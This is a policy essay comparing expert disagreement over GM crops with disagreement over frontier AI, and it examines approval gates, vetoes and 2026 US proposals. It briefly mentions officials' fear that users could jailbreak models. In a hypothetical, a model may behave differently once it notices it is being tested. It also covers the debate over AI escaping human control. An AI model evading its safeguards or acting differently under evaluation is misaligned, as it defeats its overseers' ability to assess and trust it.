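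### GM crops and AI

A government that bans an approved GM food as dangerous contradicts the expert consensus on food safety and cannot justify the ban by citing a few dissenters. A more modest claim may pass the negative consensus test. For example, a government could cite experts' doubts about 90-day trials to demand longer trials of a new crop, but not to call an existing crop poisonous.

Not all opponents of GM food look like merchants of doubt. Séralini's team answered its critics, although the promise it demanded from journalists is the kind of evasion Anderson warns about. The companies' involvement in the feeding studies that favoured GM food is also a warning sign. Anderson's tests suggest that the evidence of danger is weak, but they do not show that the people who worry about it are dishonest.

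Precaution is easier to defend for growing the crops than for eating them. Scientists disagree more about cultivation, and some of its possible harm, such as the spread of resistant weeds, is hard to undo, whereas shops can withdraw a food. But EU governments can often oppose a crop without giving reasons. If legitimacy depends on reasons, citizens have nothing to assess when a government doesn't explain its refusal, even if experts disagree.

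The disagreement about AI passes Anderson's tests more clearly. She ranks major scientific prizes as evidence of the highest expertise, and the three winners of the Turing Award for modern AI disagree about the danger. AI companies employ both people who warn of catastrophe and people who dismiss it, so payment by interested parties does not distinguish the two sides. Specialists have reached no consensus against either the claim that advanced AI could escape human control or the claim that people will be able to control it.

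A government could therefore refuse to approve an AI system for fear of catastrophe without imposing a falsehood on anyone. But the experts disagree mainly about future systems, so the government would still need evidence that the system under review was dangerous. A minister who cited the risk of extinction to block a foreign model, while permitting an equally capable domestic one, would fail the test that conduct must match the stated reasons.

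The case for making an exception for grave and irreversible harms is strongest for AI, because it could cause human extinction. This argument supports a delay for as long as researchers might learn something useful by waiting. It is a weaker argument for a permanent ban, which would also give up any cures and wealth that AI might bring.

Debates about legitimacy usually focus on whether governments can justify bans, because bans restrict what people may do. Christiansen and colleagues state the underlying principle more broadly: everyone affected by a policy should be able to reasonably accept it. A person who dislikes GM food can avoid it if shops label it, but nobody could opt out of an AI catastrophe. A government that permitted a system with a 5% chance of causing one would owe a justification to people who had never used it, including many in other countries who had no vote on the decision.

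## How would expert disagreement act on an approval gate for frontier AI?

No US statute requires a company to get permission before it releases a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). Expert disagreement has therefore mostly affected attempts to regulate AI, not decisions about particular models. California's governor vetoed one such bill in 2024. In 2026 federal officials blocked two models even though there was no approval gate, and politicians and companies began to argue over who should have the power to block other models.

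### California's governor vetoes a rule

Senate Bill 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to give the state attorney general their plans for preventing catastrophes and be able to switch off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. But developers would not have needed the state's approval to release a model.

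Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, opposed it. The split resembled the wider disagreement over whether advanced AI could escape human control.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not mention the disagreement among experts, and he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this might give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, and he wanted any regulation to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

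The danger of smaller models, which Newsom cited when he vetoed the bill, is at least as good a reason to widen it. Demanding empirical evidence favours whatever happens by default, because nobody can observe how a future system will fail before somebody builds it. In India, Jairam Ramesh cited a lack of scientific consensus to keep a GM aubergine off the market, whereas Newsom cited a lack of evidence to reject a restriction, which left AI models on the market.

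Newsom might have found the bill harder to veto if Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Li had all supported it. But industry pressure could also explain the veto. Newsom noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Michigan Public (2024) reported that he was concerned the requirements could burden them.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice and chose Li as one of its three leaders. In June 2025 the group recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders test their models, and that companies report dangerous incidents. It also recommended legal protection for whistleblowers, but did not propose that the state license models. In comments on a draft of the report, LawAI, a legal research institute, warned that any threshold based on a model's size would become outdated, and might then cover models that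 no longer deserved special attention or miss smaller ones that had become dangerous. LawAI wanted the law to include a way to update the threshold, which the final version of SB 1047 had largely lacked.

In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. As AINews notes, most leading companies already published safety reports voluntarily, so the main change was to make them compulsory and fine companies that didn't comply. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047, praised the new bill for its "respect for technical reality".

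Expert disagreement may have weakened California's rule without preventing it. Experts who disagree about the risk of extinction can still agree that a company should publish how it tests its models. The dispute over glyphosate may similarly have shortened its EU licence without preventing renewal.

### Federal officials block two models

In early June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a model for general use. Vetted organisations could use a related model, Mythos 5, with some of its cybersecurity safeguards removed. Within days the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company then disabled both models for everyone. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), it complained that the order "did not provide specific details of its national security concern".

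Officials feared that hostile users might "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Later in June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). It lifted the remaining restrictions at the end of the month. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. That description does not include any test that Fable had failed in early June and passed by the end of the month.

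It is hard to say whether this was a politicised veto. A real risk of jailbreaking would be a safety reason, but the government had published no risk assessment to compare its decision with. A critic at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the government had forced the models offline "without any public explanation".

The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had tried to designate the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not change its contract to permit "all lawful use" of its technology, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction against that designation in March, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The dispute is a reason to want evidence for the June order, but it does not show that the order was retaliation,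 and disagreement among scientists played no visible part.

Political officials also disagreed over a draft executive order, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, wanted little or no regulation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted stricter controls on advanced models, and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles wanted companies to voluntarily let the government examine new models.

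In late September six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary. By October the administration also had something close to an approval gate, an unpublished framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, so they could not tell how officials would treat a model on which experts disagreed.

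### Who would decide under the proposals of 2026?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for companies to improve AI more slowly. In November he set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Under these principles, companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.

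The government could then block a model's training, internal use or release if the model posed an "unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants officials to follow a defined administrative process so that their decisions are not arbitrary or secret. But officials would still have to decide how much risk is "unacceptable", and because the government's power is to block, companies could presumably go ahead unless it acted.

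Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. After that, the company can go ahead unless an agency extends the period, so divided officials could not delay it indefinitely just by failing to decide.

In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill would make models much harder to block. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. The judge would owe no deference to the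 department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the bill does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

The leaked bill might also reduce the amount of disagreement officials see. Companies would have to hire outside evaluators, but the evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Those who often raised alarms would then lose customers, and those who remained might agree with one another more than experts as a whole do. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July, would instead require evaluators to have a licence.

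Under Anthropic's leaked bill, the Commerce Department could not have set standards for evaluators or defined what counts as a safe model. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the year before, it had written that regulators should be able to "update rules as needed". The bill would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised changes after the criticism. In the November essay, Amodei argued that federal law should mostly set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further.

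Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban instead of an approval gate. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that their bill, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under the bill, experts would argue less about whether a system was dangerous and more about whether it had one of the listed traits. Judging by the magazine's headline, critics fear that the list would cover models already in use.

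| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | If experts disagree about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | A government agency | Company assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators | Officials judge whether the risk is acceptable |
| Leaked Anthropic bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Proof of an imminent threat of catastrophe | The model stays available unless the government persuades the judge |
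| Sanders and Casar's bill | Congress, in advance | Whether the system has a listed trait | The ban still applies |

Congress has not passed the ban. In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. Disagreement among experts makes any ban harder to pass and would also make it harder to repeal.

Another group of senators, including Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, is working on a narrower bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, according to Semafor. Agreement may be easier if they leave out the disputed question of whether people could lose control of AI.

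### Do the proposals serve the companies?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains enough influence over its regulators that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. In an October 2025 post, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that he also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. On this theory, testing and licensing costs would burden smaller rivals most.

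In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the companies regulate themselves. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown, which could help the company keep its lead.

Hashim also thought the leaked bill served Anthropic's business interests, but by making the rules too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the bill showed that Anthropic feared government action against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules on everyone. The June order had given the company a reason to fear such action. This explanation fits the leaked bill better than Sacks's theory does, because self-certified evaluators would be cheap for Anthropic's smaller rivals as well.

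Anthropic has also accepted some delays. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). It estimates that a 14-day wait after every improvement would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require would postpone it by about two months. The delay in training is therefore better evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifices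 than that it has made AI much safer.

Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but expects its decisions to be contested because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. The group prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Like a fixed waiting period, a cap would apply whether or not experts agreed that a particular model was dangerous. They would still disagree about where to set the cap.

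Who chooses the evaluators matters regardless of who gains from the rules, because a developer that chose them could influence both the evidence and how divided the experts appear.

### One model under three gates

Suppose seven evaluators test a new model and estimate the chance that, within a year, it causes a disaster of the size named in Anthropic's leaked bill. Four say 0.1%, because the model passed every safety test. The other three say 5%, because the model sometimes remarked that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in real use.

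Suppose the agency must publish its reasons, and the law tells it to block a model if the risk exceeds 1%. Of seven risk estimates, four are 0.1% and three are 5%. The median is 0.1%, which is below the limit, but the average is about 2.2%, which is above it. The agency could justify either decision unless the law also told it how to combine the estimates. A judge would probably accept either one, since the US Supreme Court has held that an agency may rely on its own qualified experts when specialists disagree.

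This gives the head of the agency a lot of freedom. A political appointee could cite the three worried evaluators to punish a company, or the other four to please it. If all seven had put the risk at 0.1%, a refusal on safety grounds would openly contradict the evidence, as Kathleen Sebelius's did when she overruled the FDA on emergency contraception.

Publishing its reasons would still help, because outsiders could check whether the agency had treated a rival's model the same way. The agency could also require more tests or allow a limited release, rather than fully approve or refuse a model. US officials chose a limited release in June, when they restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 organisations first, but they did not publish an assessment.

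In a hypothetical vote on a frontier model, 20 governments of equal size take part, and 13 must agree either to permit the model or to reject it. Whatever the evaluators find, seven governments vote to permit it and six vote to reject it. The other seven follow the evaluators if they agree and abstain if they don't. If all the evaluators put the risk at 0.1%, the model gets 14 votes and goes on sale. If they all put it at 5%, 13 governments vote against it and it is rejected. If the evaluators split, the vote is seven for and six against, so neither side reaches 13 and the result is "no opinion".

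The rules must then provide for a deadlock. In the EU, the Commission could approve the model or put off a decision. It has approved some GM crops and put off decisions on others. Without such a fallback, the model would stay off the market. Abstaining governments would not have to give reasons, so nobody could tell whether they doubted the safety tests or wanted to protect a domestic company.

Delay would also hurt an AI company more than a seed company. Pioneer's maize application was pending for years, whereas Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A year without a decision could make a model almost worthless to its developer, even if no government voted against it.

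Refusal would not protect these governments from every danger either. If another country released the model and it helped someone make a biological weapon, the disease could cross borders. The governments that had refused would then have given up the model's benefits while still facing much of the risk. A vote to refuse would protect them more if the developers' home countries had agreed to follow it.

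Suppose a frontier AI model can be released unless the government persuades a court to block it, and the judge requires proof that a disaster is more likely than not, the usual standard in US civil cases. The government would lose, because even the three most worried evaluators put the chance at only 5%. It would also lose if all seven agreed on 5%, which is a serious risk, so under that reading expert disagreement makes no difference.

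If a judge instead decided that a 5% chance of disaster counts as an imminent threat, the split among the evaluators would matter a great deal. The government would call the three worried evaluators as witnesses, the developer would call the other four, and a judge with no technical training would have to choose between them. Under the leaked bill, the judge could not simply defer to the Commerce Department's experts. If both sides were equally convincing, the government would probably lose because it would have the burden of proof.

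| Gate | All seven say 0.1% | Four say 0.1%, three say 5% | All seven say 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency with a 1% limit | Permitted | Depends on how the agency combines the estimates | Blocked |
| Vote of governments | Permitted | No opinion | Rejected |
| Court requiring proof that disaster is more likely than not | Released | Released | Released |

The court would prevent almost every politicised veto, but also justified ones. Mistakes could be hard to undo. If the developer had released the model for download before the judge ruled, a later order could not recall every copy. The vote is the gate most likely to turn disagreement into an unexplained delay. The agency responds most to expert advice, which makes it valuable when experts agree but easier to influence politically when they are divided.

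### Is AI more exposed to vetoes than GM crops were?

Politicians who want to block an AI model can quote the people who make them. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for a slowdown, LawAI reports in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says about 1,337 people signed the employees' letter on pacing AI, including chief scientists of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. European ministers who opposed GM maize had no comparable warnings from Monsanto's chief executive or its scientists.

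But these people want rules that apply to everyone, which is different from wanting the government to stop their own next product. The leaked bill shows how far a company that warns about AI may go to limit the government's power to block a model.

Rivalry between countries could lead to more vetoes or fewer. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and politicians who share this fear will hesitate to block models from their own country. Governments have less reason to hesitate over blocking foreign models, and may restrict foreign access to their own models, as the United States did in June. GM crops also caused trade disputes, but European governments did not fear that such crops would give a rival a military advantage.

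The lack of an agreed assessor probably increases the danger most. In Europe, EFSA gave a clear opinion on each GM crop, so anyone could see when governments voted against its advice. Companies, private evaluators and government testers all assess frontier AI, but there is no official body whose verdict the others accept. A politician can therefore refuse to approve a model without visibly overriding anyone. An official body would make such refusals easier to identify, though not necessarily rarer.

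AI has two protections that GM crops lacked in Europe. Companies can usually release a model unless officials act, and AI has powerful users. The June order cut off the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency that was already using the latest Mythos model, and the government lifted all the restrictions within three weeks. The agency's loss of access may not have influenced that decision, but European livestock farmers, who used GM feed, helped to protect imports of it.

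Under present US arrangements, AI therefore seems less exposed than GM crops were to years of deadlock, but more exposed to a sudden order that nobody outside the government can check. That would change if countries adopted an approval gate like the EU's. When the European Commission broke a deadlock over GM imports, it could cite EFSA, but a body breaking a deadlock over AI might have only a divided panel to cite.
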